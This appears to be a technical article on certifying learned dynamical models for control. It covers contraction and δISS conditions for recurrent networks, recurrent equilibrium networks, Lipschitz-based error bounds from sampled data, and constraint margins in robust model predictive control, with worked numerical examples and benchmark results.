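s + (1 − s)·‖R_g‖·(s + ¼·‖R_f‖) + ¼·‖R_f‖·(1 + c) < 1

With s = 0.7, c = 0.8, ‖R_g‖ = 0.5 and ‖R_f‖ = 0.2, the network fails the published condition, whose left side is 1.05, but satisfies the improved condition, whose left side is 0.90.

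The more common gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses separate gates for the two jobs that f does in an MGU. A gate z sets how much of the old state to keep, and f sets how much of it the candidate receives. The same calculation shows that a GRU is δISS if

‖R_g‖·(s_f + ¼·‖R_f‖) + ¼·‖R_z‖·(1 + c)/(1 − s_z) < 1

where s_f and s_z are the upper limits of the two gates.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors from step to step, a cell and an output, so the comparison gives two coupled inequalities:

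|δcell⁺| ≤ s_f·|δcell| + a·|δh|

|δh⁺| ≤ s_o·|δcell⁺| + e·|δh|

Here s_f, s_i and s_o are the upper limits of the forget, input and output gates. If c is again the limit on the candidate, the cell stays within M = s_i·c/(1 − s_f), provided it starts there. The other two numbers are a = s_i·‖R_g‖ + ¼·‖R_i‖·c + ¼·‖R_f‖·M and e = ¼·‖R_o‖·tanh(M). Both differences fade, and the network is δISS, if

s_o·a < (1 − s_f)·(1 − e)

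For example, let s_f = 0.8, s_i = s_o = 0.7, c = 0.8 and ‖R_g‖ = 0.2, with a norm of 0.1 for each gate's recurrent weights. The left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.195, so the network satisfies the condition. If the forget gate can reach 0.95, the left side rises to 0.31 and the right side falls to 0.05, so it fails. An LSTM retains information for a long time by keeping its forget gate close to 1, so the condition restricts the long-term memory that people usually choose an LSTM for.

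All these gate limits depend on the input range. If the inputs are scaled by the largest value in the training data and the plant later receives a larger one, the δISS proof no longer applies. Scaling by the largest input the actuators can produce is safer.

### Penalize, then check

The usual way to impose such a condition is to add a penalty to the training objective whenever the left side exceeds a threshold such as 0.99. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, so De Carli and colleagues check it during training and save a network only if it passes. They also try a warm start, which adjusts the initial weights until they pass before training begins. This helps because the standard initialization sets the forget gate's bias to 1, which makes s at least 0.73. A third technique projects R_g after every training step to keep its norm below 1, which guarantees ISS but not δISS.

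The experiments used networks with seven hidden units, trained 30 times with each method on data from a simulated pH reactor. Networks trained without a penalty never met the stability condition, but they may still have been stable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the penalty, the median MGU run met it in 80% of training epochs, and with the warm start in 85%. Projection raised this above 90% but made predictions clearly worse.

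The loss of accuracy from enforcing δISS is easier to see on Silverbox, a set of measurements from an electronic circuit that imitates a vibrating mechanical system. On the standard test with the widest range of amplitudes, the error was 6.88 millivolts for the stable MGU and 24.38 for a stable GRU, against 2.80 for an unconstrained GRU in an earlier comparison. The stable MGU's error is about two and a half times that of the unconstrained GRU, though De Carli and colleagues describe the loss as marginal. Some of the loss may come from the condition being stricter than stability requires, rather than from stability itself.

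A check after training can guarantee stability only if it covers every state and input. The weight conditions above meet this requirement because they use norms. Pouladi (2026), in *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models*, instead penalizes violations of a contraction inequality at sampled states and inputs. The paper's theorem assumes that the inequality holds at every state and input, which sampling cannot establish.

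### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A direct parameterization makes both the penalty and the check unnecessary. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay and colleagues consists of a linear system connected to a layer of neurons:

x⁺ = A·x + B₁·w + B₂·u + b_x

w = φ(v), with v = C₁·x + D₁₁·w + D₁₂·u + b_v

y = C₂·x + D₂₁·w + D₂₂·u + b_y

The neurons' outputs w appear on both sides of the second line, so the computer generally has to solve an equation at every time step, which is where the word "equilibrium" comes from. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the computer can evaluate them in order. A deep feedforward network is a special case of this acyclic version.

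Conditions for contraction that use these matrices directly aren't convex in the weights. Revay and colleagues therefore multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the equation for v by a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries. With F = E·A, G = E·B₁, C = Λ·C₁ and D = Λ·D₁₁, the network is contracting if some matrix P makes

[ E + Eᵀ − P, −Cᵀ, Fᵀ ; −C, 2Λ − D − Dᵀ, Gᵀ ; F, G, P ]

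positive definite. Every entry is linear in the unknowns, so this is an LMI.

The proof measures the distance between two copies by V = (E·δx)ᵀP⁻¹(E·δx) and has three steps:

1. The LMI implies that V at the next step is less than δxᵀ(E + Eᵀ − P)δx − 2·Σ λᵢ·δwᵢ·(δvᵢ − δwᵢ), where λᵢ are the diagonal entries of Λ.
2. The sum is never negative if the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1. LipSDP uses the same fact.
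3. The remaining term, δxᵀ(E + Eᵀ − P)δx, is at most the current V, because (E − P)ᵀP⁻¹(E − P) has no negative eigenvalue.

So V falls at every step, whatever the input.

To satisfy the LMI automatically, training adjusts an arbitrary square matrix X and computes

H = XᵀX + εI

with a small positive ε. H is positive definite for every X, because vᵀXᵀXv is the squared length of X·v and can't be negative. The weights come from setting the LMI's matrix equal to H and reading off its blocks. The bottom row gives F, G and P, the middle row gives C, Λ and D, and E is half the sum of the top-left block and P, plus any antisymmetric matrix. The input weights, output weights and biases are free.

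A network with one state and one neuron shows how this works. Let

X = [ 1, −1, 1 ; 0, 1, 2 ; 0, 0, 0 ]

and ignore the tiny ε. Then

H = [ 1, −1, 1 ; −1, 2, 1 ; 1, 1, 5 ]

so F = 1, G = 1, P = 5, C = 1, Λ = 1 and E = (1 + 5)/2 = 3. If the input enters through the neuron with weight 1, the model is

x⁺ = (x + tanh(x + u))/3

Its slope in x is always between 1/3 and 2/3, so it is contracting. If a training step changes the −1 in X to −4, the same recipe gives x⁺ = (x − 2·tanh(0.47x + 0.12u))/3, which is quite different but also contracting.

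A designer can also set the rate of contraction by replacing P with P/α² in the top-left block of the LMI, which ensures that the distance is multiplied by at most α at each step. Revay and colleagues use P/α, which guarantees only a factor of √α, so setting α = 0.81 in their formula guarantees a rate of 0.9.

### Setting the incremental gain

Every contracting REN has a finite incremental gain in the energy norm, but it could be very large. To keep it below a chosen γ, Revay and colleagues add terms to H that depend on the input and output weights. When the input has no direct path to the output (D₂₂ = 0), these terms are

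(1/γ)·(M₁M₁ᵀ + M₂M₂ᵀ)

where M₁ stacks 0, −Λ·D₁₂ and E·B₂, and M₂ stacks C₂ᵀ, D₂₁ᵀ and 0. Larger input or output weights, or a smaller γ, increase H, and the recipe then produces a more strongly damped model.

In the one-neuron example with output y = x and γ = 1, the extra terms add 1 to each of the first two diagonal entries of H. E becomes 3.5, Λ becomes 1.5, and the model becomes

x⁺ = (x + tanh((x + u)/1.5))/3.5

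A small constant input now changes the output by 0.36 times the input's size, compared with 1 times before. This gain is well below the limit, and training could change X to bring it closer.

Large RENs need many parameters. X has 2n + q rows and columns for n states and q neurons, so one benchmark model with 75 states and 150 neurons needs 90,000 numbers for X alone. The robust recurrent deep network (R2DN), introduced in 2025 as a successor, replaces the layer of interconnected neurons with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, such as a stack of sandwich layers. A direct parameterization of the linear part makes the loop contracting for every such network. The R2DN has no equation to solve within a time step, and its deep network can gain layers without enlarging the matrix in the LMI. The drawback is that the proof treats the whole network as one block with a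 Lipschitz bound of 1 and doesn't use the slope limits of individual neurons.

### Benchmarks on an aircraft and a circuit

Revay and colleagues compared RENs with an LSTM and an ordinary recurrent network (RNN) of similar size on two public data sets. The first contains accelerations measured at three points on an F-16 fighter while a device under one wing shook it on the ground. For this data set, they trained models of about 118,000 parameters each on four recordings of 73,728 samples each and tested them on three others. The second data set comes from a Wiener–Hammerstein system (a static nonlinearity between two linear filters) with strong internal noise. The models for this data set had about 42,000 parameters each.

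For each trained model, they searched for pairs of input signals with the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. The search can only give a lower bound on the incremental gain, so for RENs it complements the guaranteed upper bound. These are the results for acyclic RENs on the F-16 data:

| Guaranteed bound | Largest ratio found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
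| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None set | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The error is the energy norm of the prediction error divided by that of the measured output. Bounds of up to 40 are nearly tight, since the search found ratios of about 90% of the bound. At a bound of 100, either fitting the data no longer requires all the allowed gain or the search missed the worst pair. The guarantee would add about 4 percentage points of error for a controller that can tolerate a gain of 40, but would nearly double the error for one that requires a bound of 10.

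RENs with a loose bound or none had slightly lower test errors than the LSTM on both data sets. Their sensitivity was typically about 10% of the RNN's on the F-16 data and 1% on the Wiener–Hammerstein data. In one test of the F-16 models, using input changes with an energy norm below 0.05, the RNN amplified its change 980 times and the LSTM 290 times, compared with 37 and 8.6 times for two RENs with set bounds. An earlier contracting network without the D₁₁ term had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the REN, so the older model's limited structure caused most of its loss of accuracy from contraction.

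RENs with a full D₁₁ had errors 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than acyclic RENs at every bound. There is therefore little reason to use one, since it requires solving an equation at each time step.

### Sharper conditions and known structure

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, examined how much a condition gains from the fact that ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease. For simple recurrent networks in discrete time, they show that the diagonal condition of D'Amico and colleagues is exactly what remains if the activations' slopes can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Restricting the slopes to between 0 and 1 admits more networks. Consider two neurons that both receive 0.8 times the difference of the two states:

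x₁⁺ = tanh(0.8·(x₁ − x₂) + u₁), x₂⁺ = tanh(0.8·(x₁ − x₂) + u₂)

This network fails the diagonal condition because the condition also covers activations with negative slope, which could move x₁ up and x₂ down and multiply their difference by 1.6. With tanh, both states move in the same direction, so a change in x₁ − x₂ shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size at each step, and the network is contracting. The sharper LMI proves this. For this type of network, the sharper LMI is the same as the LMI for RENs, so RENs already benefit from it.

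The improvement is larger in continuous time. For

dx/dt = −x + tanh(w·x + u)

a condition that ignores the sign of the slope requires w to lie between −1 and 1, but the system is contracting for any w below 1, even −100. Gokhale and colleagues also give a formula for the weight matrices that satisfy their continuous-time LMI with a contraction rate of c:

W = 2√(1 − c) · Q^(−1/2) · S · P^(1/2) − Q⁻¹ · P

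During training, Q can be any positive diagonal matrix, P any positive definite matrix, and S any matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. The formula produces every matrix that satisfies the LMI and no others. For a single neuron, it gives exactly the numbers w ≤ 1 − c. The formula was used to fit an eight-neuron model to a two-tank water system. An integral controller designed afterwards made the model follow a changing reference level.

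These parameterizations make it hard to use knowledge of how the parts of a plant connect. In a chain of three tanks, the third can't directly affect the first, so certain weights should be zero. Computing the weights of a REN from XᵀX usually makes them nonzero. Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues keep them at zero in *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026). They fix the internal weights before training, in a pattern that matches the plant, and fit only the output weights.

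In their model, the output also feeds back into the state. During training they substitute the measured output, so the states don't depend on the unknown weights and fitting becomes a convex problem. Once the model runs on its own predictions, the output weights affect its stability, and an LMI added to the same problem ensures δISS. The problem splits into one part per subsystem, and each part needs to exchange data only with its neighbours. However, training can't improve the fixed internal weights, so they have to be suitable from the start. Noise in the measured output can also bias a least-squares fit, so Ravasio and colleagues offer an alternative that assumes a known bound on the noise.

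### What contracting models cannot represent

A contracting model has at most one equilibrium for each constant input. If it had two, trajectories starting at each would stay there, and the distance between them would not shrink as contraction requires. A contracting model therefore can't describe a light switch, a buckled strip that can rest on either side, or a valve that sticks in different positions depending on where it was before.

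Sustained self-oscillation is impossible for a similar reason. If the model oscillated under a constant input, a second copy could start from the state that the first would reach half a period later. Both copies would receive the same input, so they would have to converge, but they would stay half a period apart. The same argument applies to a periodic input. Shifting a trajectory by one period of the input gives another valid trajectory, and the two must converge, so the response has to settle into the input's period. The model therefore can't reproduce a plant that swings five times a second when shaken ten times a second.

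More data or a larger network can't remove these limits, and good test results can hide them. One of Pouladi's benchmarks is a Van der Pol oscillator, which oscillates without any input. In tests with an oscillating input, the model trained with a contraction penalty had an average squared error of 0.0019 over 200 steps, compared with 0.345 for an ordinary model. A model that contracted for every input would come to rest when the input stopped, but the real oscillator would keep oscillating. So either the penalty failed to enforce contraction everywhere or the model is wrong for zero input.

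A bound on the energy gain is less restrictive because it doesn't compare trajectories. Kojima and Okamoto used their projection to learn the system

dx/dt = x·(1 − x²) + u

which can rest at −1 or 1 when u is zero. They measured V from the nearer of the two, V = min((x − 1)², (x + 1)²), and the trained model reproduced both resting states. Ordinary networks failed to find both, even with 3,000 training signals. The designer has to know roughly where the resting states are, though, and the model has no bound on how far apart two nearby trajectories can drift.

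A contracting model can follow a plant that isn't contracting if it keeps receiving measurements. Revay and colleagues simulated a heat-like process at 51 points along a line, with a local reaction that tends towards either of two values. Simulations started from different states did not converge to each other. The researchers trained a contracting REN to estimate all 51 values from a measurement at the midpoint and the known value at the ends. Its estimates quickly approached the true values from a wrong initial guess. Contraction makes the effect of that guess fade, and the measurements show which way the process went.

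## Setting the bound and estimating the worst-case model error

In the landing example, a limit of 0.5 newtons on the force error kept the drone within 5 cm of its planned height, but the calculation assumed that limit without justifying it. Recorded data show a model's error only at the sampled points, while a robust controller needs a limit that holds over the whole operating region. If both the plant and the network have known Lipschitz bounds, the errors at the samples can be used to limit the error at all the points in between.

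### From errors at samples to a bound everywhere

Let f be the plant's true function, g the network trained to imitate it, and ε₀ the largest error at any sample. Suppose every point x in the operating region lies within a distance r of some sample s. Between x and s, the plant's output changes by at most L_plant·r and the network's by at most L_network·r. Therefore

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(s)‖ + ‖f(s) − g(s)‖ + ‖g(s) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε₀ + (L_plant + L_network)·r

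With ε₀ = 0.01, constants of 1.5 and 2, and r = 0.005, the error is at most 0.01 + 3.5 × 0.005 = 0.0275. Better training can reduce only the first term, so the bound can't fall below 0.0175 without more samples or smaller constants.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the plant's output rising as steeply as possible while the network's falls as steeply as possible. A well-trained network's output usually stays close to the plant's between samples, but the samples alone don't guarantee this.

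Measured outputs are also slightly wrong. If they can be off by up to c, the bound grows by c. Wei and colleagues include this term in their theorem, but their algorithm for computing the bounds omits it and treats the measured values as exact.

### The cost of covering the region

Suppose the operating region is a unit cube and we measure distance by the largest difference in any component (the peak norm of a vector). A sample with r = 0.005 covers a cube with sides of 0.01, so each axis needs 100 samples. Two dimensions need 100² = 10⁴ samples and six need 100⁶ = 10¹². At 100 measurements a second, collecting them would take 100 seconds in two dimensions and about 317 years in six.

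The radius and the Lipschitz constants must use the same norm. In six dimensions, the corner of a cube is √6 times as far from its centre in Euclidean distance as in the peak norm. If the constants are Euclidean, the grid must be finer by that factor along every axis, which multiplies the number of samples by 216.

These counts also assume an ideal grid. A flight log follows the paths the drone happened to fly, and r is the largest gap in the region, however densely the log covers the rest.

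A residual model can require far fewer samples because it only has to cover the part that the physical model leaves out, and its Lipschitz constant may be much smaller. If the constants in the example fell from 1.5 and 2 to 0.3 each, r could grow from 0.005 to 0.029 with the same error bound. In six dimensions, that cuts the number of samples by a factor of about 39,000.

### Where the plant's constant comes from

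The most reliable way to obtain a Lipschitz constant is from the physics of the system. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives the constant for a vertically moving drone from its equations. In each time step of 0.05 seconds, the height changes by 0.05 times the velocity, and drag slightly reduces the velocity. The one-step map therefore has a constant of at most 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 with respect to the state. A formula can also give a bound when one of its coefficients is uncertain. If drag is c·v² and c is at most 0.03, the slope of the drag with respect to velocity is at most 2 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.6 at speeds up to 10 metres per second.

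Without such knowledge, the obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, notes that this estimate never exceeds the true constant if the data are free of noise. It may therefore be too small for the covering argument, which needs an upper bound.

Noise distorts the estimate in the other direction. Suppose each measured output can be off by 0.01. Two samples 0.1 apart can then give a slope that is wrong by 0.2, while two samples 0.001 apart can give one that is wrong by 20. The estimate grows without limit as the data become denser. Calliess corrects it by subtracting twice the noise limit ē from each output difference:

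largest value of (|y_i − y_j| − 2ē) / ‖s_i − s_j‖ over all pairs of samples

In one of his examples, with noise of up to 0.5, the correction lowered the estimate from 128 to 2.4. The example divides by the square root of the distance, which suits functions with steeper local changes. The corrected estimate is again a lower bound on the true constant, and it depends on a correct noise limit. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, propose a least-squares estimator that needs little prior knowledge of the noise.

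Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that the Lipschitz constant is a supremum over all inputs, so no estimator can provide an upper bound from an incomplete sample. Keslin constructs a lower confidence bound that converges to the true constant as the data accumulate. Relaxing the confidence level makes this bound exceed the true constant more often, but not reliably.

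Some papers attach probabilities to their estimates of the Lipschitz constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) requires at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples, or 691 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. With probability 0.999, less than 1% of the sampling distribution then violates the estimated constant. The paper concludes that the estimate is close to the true constant, but this doesn't follow, because the slope could be much steeper in the part that violates it.

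Estimating the Lipschitz constant also requires many more samples in high dimensions. In the worst-case analysis of *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the number of random samples needed for a margin of δ grows as (1/δ)²ⁿ⁻¹ in n dimensions. For δ = 0.1, this is 10³ in two dimensions and 10¹¹ in six, multiplied by a factor that depends on the dimension.

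An engineer who has only data has to apply a safety factor to the estimated Lipschitz constant and state the result as an assumption. It helps to report how large the true constant could be before the guarantee fails.

### Lipschitz interpolation

If a Lipschitz constant L is known for the plant, the data can serve as a model without any training. The plant's output at a new point x differs from each sampled output by at most L times the distance between x and that sample's input, so each sample gives an upper and a lower limit on the output at x. Lipschitz interpolation predicts the midpoint between the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit, and its largest possible error is half the distance between them.

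Suppose L = 1.5 and the plant's output is 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.6 at x = 1. At x = 0.4, the first sample allows values from 0.4 to 1.6, and the second allows values from 0.7 to 2.5. The floor is 0.7 and the ceiling is 1.6, so the prediction is their midpoint, 1.15, with an error of at most 0.45. If the measurements could be off by 0.05, both limits would move outwards by that amount and the largest possible error would be 0.50.

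Without further assumptions, no method can give tighter limits, because the floor and the ceiling both have constant L and fit the data. Control engineers also call the approach nonlinear set membership, and Calliess calls it "kinky inference", after the kinks in the predicted curve. His version replaces L with the corrected slope estimate and updates it as new data arrive. In simulations of rolling oscillations in an F-4 fighter, a controller using his version tracked its target better than controllers using Gaussian processes or radial basis function networks.

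Limon, Calliess and Maciejowski, in *Learning-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use this method to build a prediction model for MPC. For a plant with a Lipschitz constant of at most ℓ, their error bound is

2·ℓ·R + 2·ē

where R is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest sample. This is the covering bound again. The interpolated model is no steeper than the plant, so the two constants add up to at most 2ℓ, and the error at a sample is at most 2ē. The designer can choose a cautiously large ℓ for the bound while the model uses the smaller estimate, so caution doesn't make the predictions follow the noise.

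Limon and colleagues also use this number to bound the difference between a prediction and the next noisy measurement, but this isn't quite right. The prediction can be 2ē above the plant's true output while the new measurement is ē below it, so the last term in this bound should be 3ē.

In *Robust learning-based MPC for nonlinear constrained systems*, Manzano, Limon and colleagues (2020) extend the approach to plants with limits on their outputs. They assume the error bound throughout, and point out that their results are only as valid as the estimate behind it. They write that any worst-case guarantee "inevitably requires a priori knowledge".

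Random noise causes less error than the worst-case bound allows. In *Lipschitz Interpolation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) prove that the predictions converge to the plant's true function as the samples fill the region, provided L is large enough and the noise sometimes comes close to both of its limits. The lowest noise values then determine the ceiling and the highest determine the floor, so the two errors cancel at the midpoint, which is the prediction.

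The main drawback is that the basic method compares each new point with every sample, so predictions slow down as data accumulate. A network takes the same time per prediction however much data it was trained on. The kinks also cause problems for MPC software that relies on gradients. *Convergence guarantees for adaptive model predictive control with kinky inference* (2023) mentions a smoothed version that needs less computation.

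### Choosing the network's bound

The designer can choose a Lipschitz bound γ and build it into the network. If γ is far below the plant's Lipschitz constant, the network underfits, and ε₀ stays large however long training lasts.

If γ is too large, the gaps between samples dominate the bound. With the earlier numbers, raising γ from 2 to 20 increases the error bound from 0.0275 to 0.1175, and γ = 200 gives 1.02. The network may be just as accurate in all three cases, but the controller can use only the proved bound.

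A reasonable starting value for γ is therefore slightly above the plant's estimated Lipschitz constant. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend a γ at least comparable to that constant. If the largest training errors occur where the plant is steepest, γ is probably too small, and the estimate of the plant's constant may be too low as well.

The effect is clear in the error bounds Wei and colleagues computed for their three simulated systems. They divided each operating region into small boxes, found the sample that gave the lowest error bound for each box, and took the largest of these bounds. The table shows the results for their finer grid, averaged over four training runs. The last column gives the largest size of the function the networks had to learn, calculated from each system's equations and parameters.

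| System | Sandwich network | Penalized network | Ordinary network | Largest size of the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear oscillator | 0.51 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 8.5 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.90 | 2.94 | 1.10 | 3.7 |
| Arm friction | 0.83 | 3.00 | 4.11 | about 0.08 |

For the linear oscillator, the error bound for the sandwich networks was less than a quarter of the bound for the ordinary networks, although the two types had almost the same test errors. Most of the difference comes from the ordinary networks' much larger Lipschitz bounds.

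The arm friction result is much less useful than it looks. The friction term is zero when the joints are still, its estimated Lipschitz constant is 0.59, and each joint moves at no more than 0.1 radians per second, so the term can't exceed about 0.08. A model that always predicted zero would have an error bound a tenth of the best network's. The arm has four state variables, and the recorded trajectories left gaps too large for the covering argument to be useful.

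### A full example with 6.4 million samples

Alsmeier and colleagues applied the covering argument to a network that learns a control law for a chemical reactor instead of a model of the plant. A robust MPC computes the best input for each state by optimization, and the network learns to reproduce these inputs so that the controller can run faster. Collecting samples is easier than for a plant model because the MPC can compute a practically noise-free input for any state.

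The reactor's state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The input is the concentration of one chemical in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre. Alsmeier and colleagues started with a grid of 21⁴ = 194,481 states and kept the 60,626 from which the MPC could operate safely. They then estimated the control law's constant, chose the network's bound and the error limits, and calculated how densely to sample that region:

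r = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) = 0.0060

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of the control law | 3.1531 | Finite differences at 10,000 states |
| Network's Lipschitz bound | 3.5 | Imposed during training; the finished network's bound was 3.4999 |
| Target for the largest error | 0.05 | Chosen as 10% of the input range |
| Error allowed at the samples | 0.01 | Chosen; the largest after training was 0.0014 |
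| Number of samples | 6,417,883 | Grid with a covering radius of 0.0060 |
| Largest error in closed-loop tests | 0.00086 | 16,000 evaluations |

In the tests, the network controlled the simulated reactor from 100 starting states for 160 steps each without violating any constraint. It took 0.59 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 20.73 for the MPC. The largest error was 58 times smaller than the target, which suggests that the covering bound can be very pessimistic.

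The saving in running time required computing 6.4 million MPC solutions beforehand, which takes about 37 hours on one processor thread at 20.73 milliseconds each. With six concentrations instead of four, covering the full range at the same radius would require about 3 × 10¹¹ samples, or about 190 years of computation.

The word "certified" in the title needs some qualification, because nobody has proved that 3.1531 is an upper bound on the control law's Lipschitz constant. It is an estimate from finite differences, which measure slopes at selected states and can miss steeper places. Training did better than the plan required, which leaves some room for error. With the finished network's actual error and bound, the target of 0.05 still holds if the control law's constant is at most 4.6, about 45% above the estimate.

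Jumps in the control law may also be a problem, since a small change in the state can make a different input sequence optimal. If the MPC's output jumps by 0.2, any continuous network must be wrong by at least about 0.1 on one side of the jump. The theorem therefore requires each state to have a nearby sample in the same smooth part of the control law. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid doesn't ensure this.

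For some control laws, one can prove a bound on the network's error without samples. In *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022) consider MPC with a linear model, a quadratic cost and limits on the inputs. The optimal input then satisfies known quadratic inequalities, similar to those LipSDP uses for neurons. A semidefinite program combines these with the inequalities for the neurons to bound the difference between the network and the MPC over a box of states. The method requires an explicit description of the function that the network imitates, which is unavailable for a plant with unknown dynamics.

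### Statistical bounds

A statistical test needs far fewer points because it doesn't try to cover the region. Draw N independent test points from some distribution and check whether the model's error stays within the limit at each. If all of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of the distribution that violates the limit is at most

ln(1/δ) / N

For N = 16,000 and δ = 0.001, the share is at most 0.043%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the test needs no more samples for twelve inputs than for two.

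If some points fail, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true failure rate by the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), which is about 1.5 percentage points for the same numbers. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) uses this inequality to check that the error of a learned control law stays within what a robust MPC can tolerate. If the check fails, the procedure collects more samples and retrains the network.

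The result is a weaker guarantee, which limits how often the error exceeds the bound but not by how much. At 50 predictions a second, a violation rate of 0.043% would allow one violation about every 46 seconds. The guarantee also applies only to points drawn from the tested distribution, while the controller's inputs determine which states the plant visits. MPC is especially likely to leave that distribution because it searches for inputs with good predicted results, including results that are good only because the model is wrong.

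Test points must also be independent, which successive states of a trajectory are not. The 16,000 evaluations of the reactor controller came from 100 trajectories, eight of which started at deliberately chosen extreme states. The other 92 started at random, and all 92 stayed within the error limit. With 95% confidence, at most about 3.2% of randomly started trajectories would exceed it.

Gaussian processes, a common alternative to neural networks, also give probabilistic error bounds. Schoellig and colleagues note that these bounds depend on a prior assumption about the function and on a noise model. A controller can use the bounds to satisfy constraints with a stated probability, whereas a deterministic bound supports a guarantee for every case that meets its assumptions.

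The number of inputs often determines which kind of bound is practical. Covering is realistic for two to four inputs, particularly if a simulator can supply millions of samples, although the difference between the simulator and the plant then needs its own bound. A drone with 12 state components and four motor speeds has 16 inputs, so taking 100 samples along each axis would require 10³² samples. Covering is infeasible in that case unless the residual depends on only a few of the inputs.

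## Using the model in predictive control with constraint margins

Suppose a model's one-step prediction is never off by more than w = 0.01. For an MPC that plans 20 steps ahead, we also need a bound on the error of the later predictions, because it determines how far the plan must stay from the constraints. If the state must stay below 1 and a prediction could be off by 0.05, the controller has to keep the predicted state below 0.95, which is a constraint margin of 0.05. The tube is the set of states within the possible error of the prediction at each step.

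### How the error grows along the prediction

Write the plant as

x⁺ = f(x, u) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ w

where f is the model and d is its error. The prediction z starts at the measured state and follows z⁺ = f(z, u) with the same inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state, each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most w. After k steps,

‖x(k) − z(k)‖ ≤ w·(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = w·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

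or k·w if L = 1. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, credit this tube to Marruedo and colleagues, who built a robust nonlinear MPC on it in the early 2000s. Marruedo and colleagues already noted that a global Lipschitz constant can make the tube much too wide.

With w = 0.01, the margins are:

| L | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
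| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.049 |

If the state has to stay between −1 and 1, a margin of 1.87 leaves no allowed states. With L = 1.2, the margin passes 1 at step 17, so a 20-step plan has no solution even if the plant is resting at zero. A more accurate model could bring the last margin down to 0.05, but w would have to be 37 times smaller. By the covering argument, that takes about 37³ ≈ 50,000 times as many samples for a function of three variables. Halving the sampling period doesn't help, because L gets closer to 1 but the plan then needs 40 steps to cover the same time.

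### Why the later margins matter

MPC applies only the first input of its plan and then measures the state again, so a margin of w on the first step is enough to keep the next state within its limits. The later margins ensure that the controller will still find a valid plan at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility.

With L = 0.8, the margins are 0.01 after one step and 0.018 after two. After the controller applies the first input of a valid plan, the measured state differs from the prediction by at most 0.01. If the controller keeps the rest of the plan, the next predicted state moves by at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. That state was two steps ahead, with a margin of 0.018, and is now one step ahead, where the required margin is only 0.01. The 0.008 reduction in the margin covers the shift, so the old plan still satisfies the tightened constraints.

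The same calculation works at every later step and for every L, because consecutive margins differ by w·Lᵏ. However, the shifted plan is one input short at the end. To supply that input, a terminal condition requires the plan to end in a set where a safe input is already known.

### Contraction and added feedback

If the model contracts at a rate ρ below 1, the margin never exceeds w/(1 − ρ), however long the horizon. For ρ = 0.8 and w = 0.01, this limit is 0.05. Contracting models are therefore attractive for MPC even when long simulations aren't needed.

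A model that isn't contracting may become so under feedback. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, let v be the planned input and apply

u = v − 0.4·(x − z)

The error now follows e⁺ = 0.8e + d, so the 20-step margin falls from 1.87 to 0.05. The feedback correction needs up to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of the input range, so if u may not exceed 1, the plan must keep v below 0.98. Since MPC makes a new plan from each measurement, this feedback may never act on the plant. Recursive feasibility requires only that the old plan plus the feedback would satisfy the constraints.

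Köhler and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear systems. In *A nonlinear model predictive control framework using reference generic terminal ingredients* (2019), they assume a feedback law and an incremental Lyapunov function, which measures the distance between two trajectories and shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 at each step under that feedback. This only has to hold for trajectories that start close enough together. If the system is incrementally stable on its own, no feedback is needed. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019), from the same group, describes the tube by a single number per step, which adds little to the optimization. The error bound can also depend on the state and input, so margins can be narrower where the model is more accurate.

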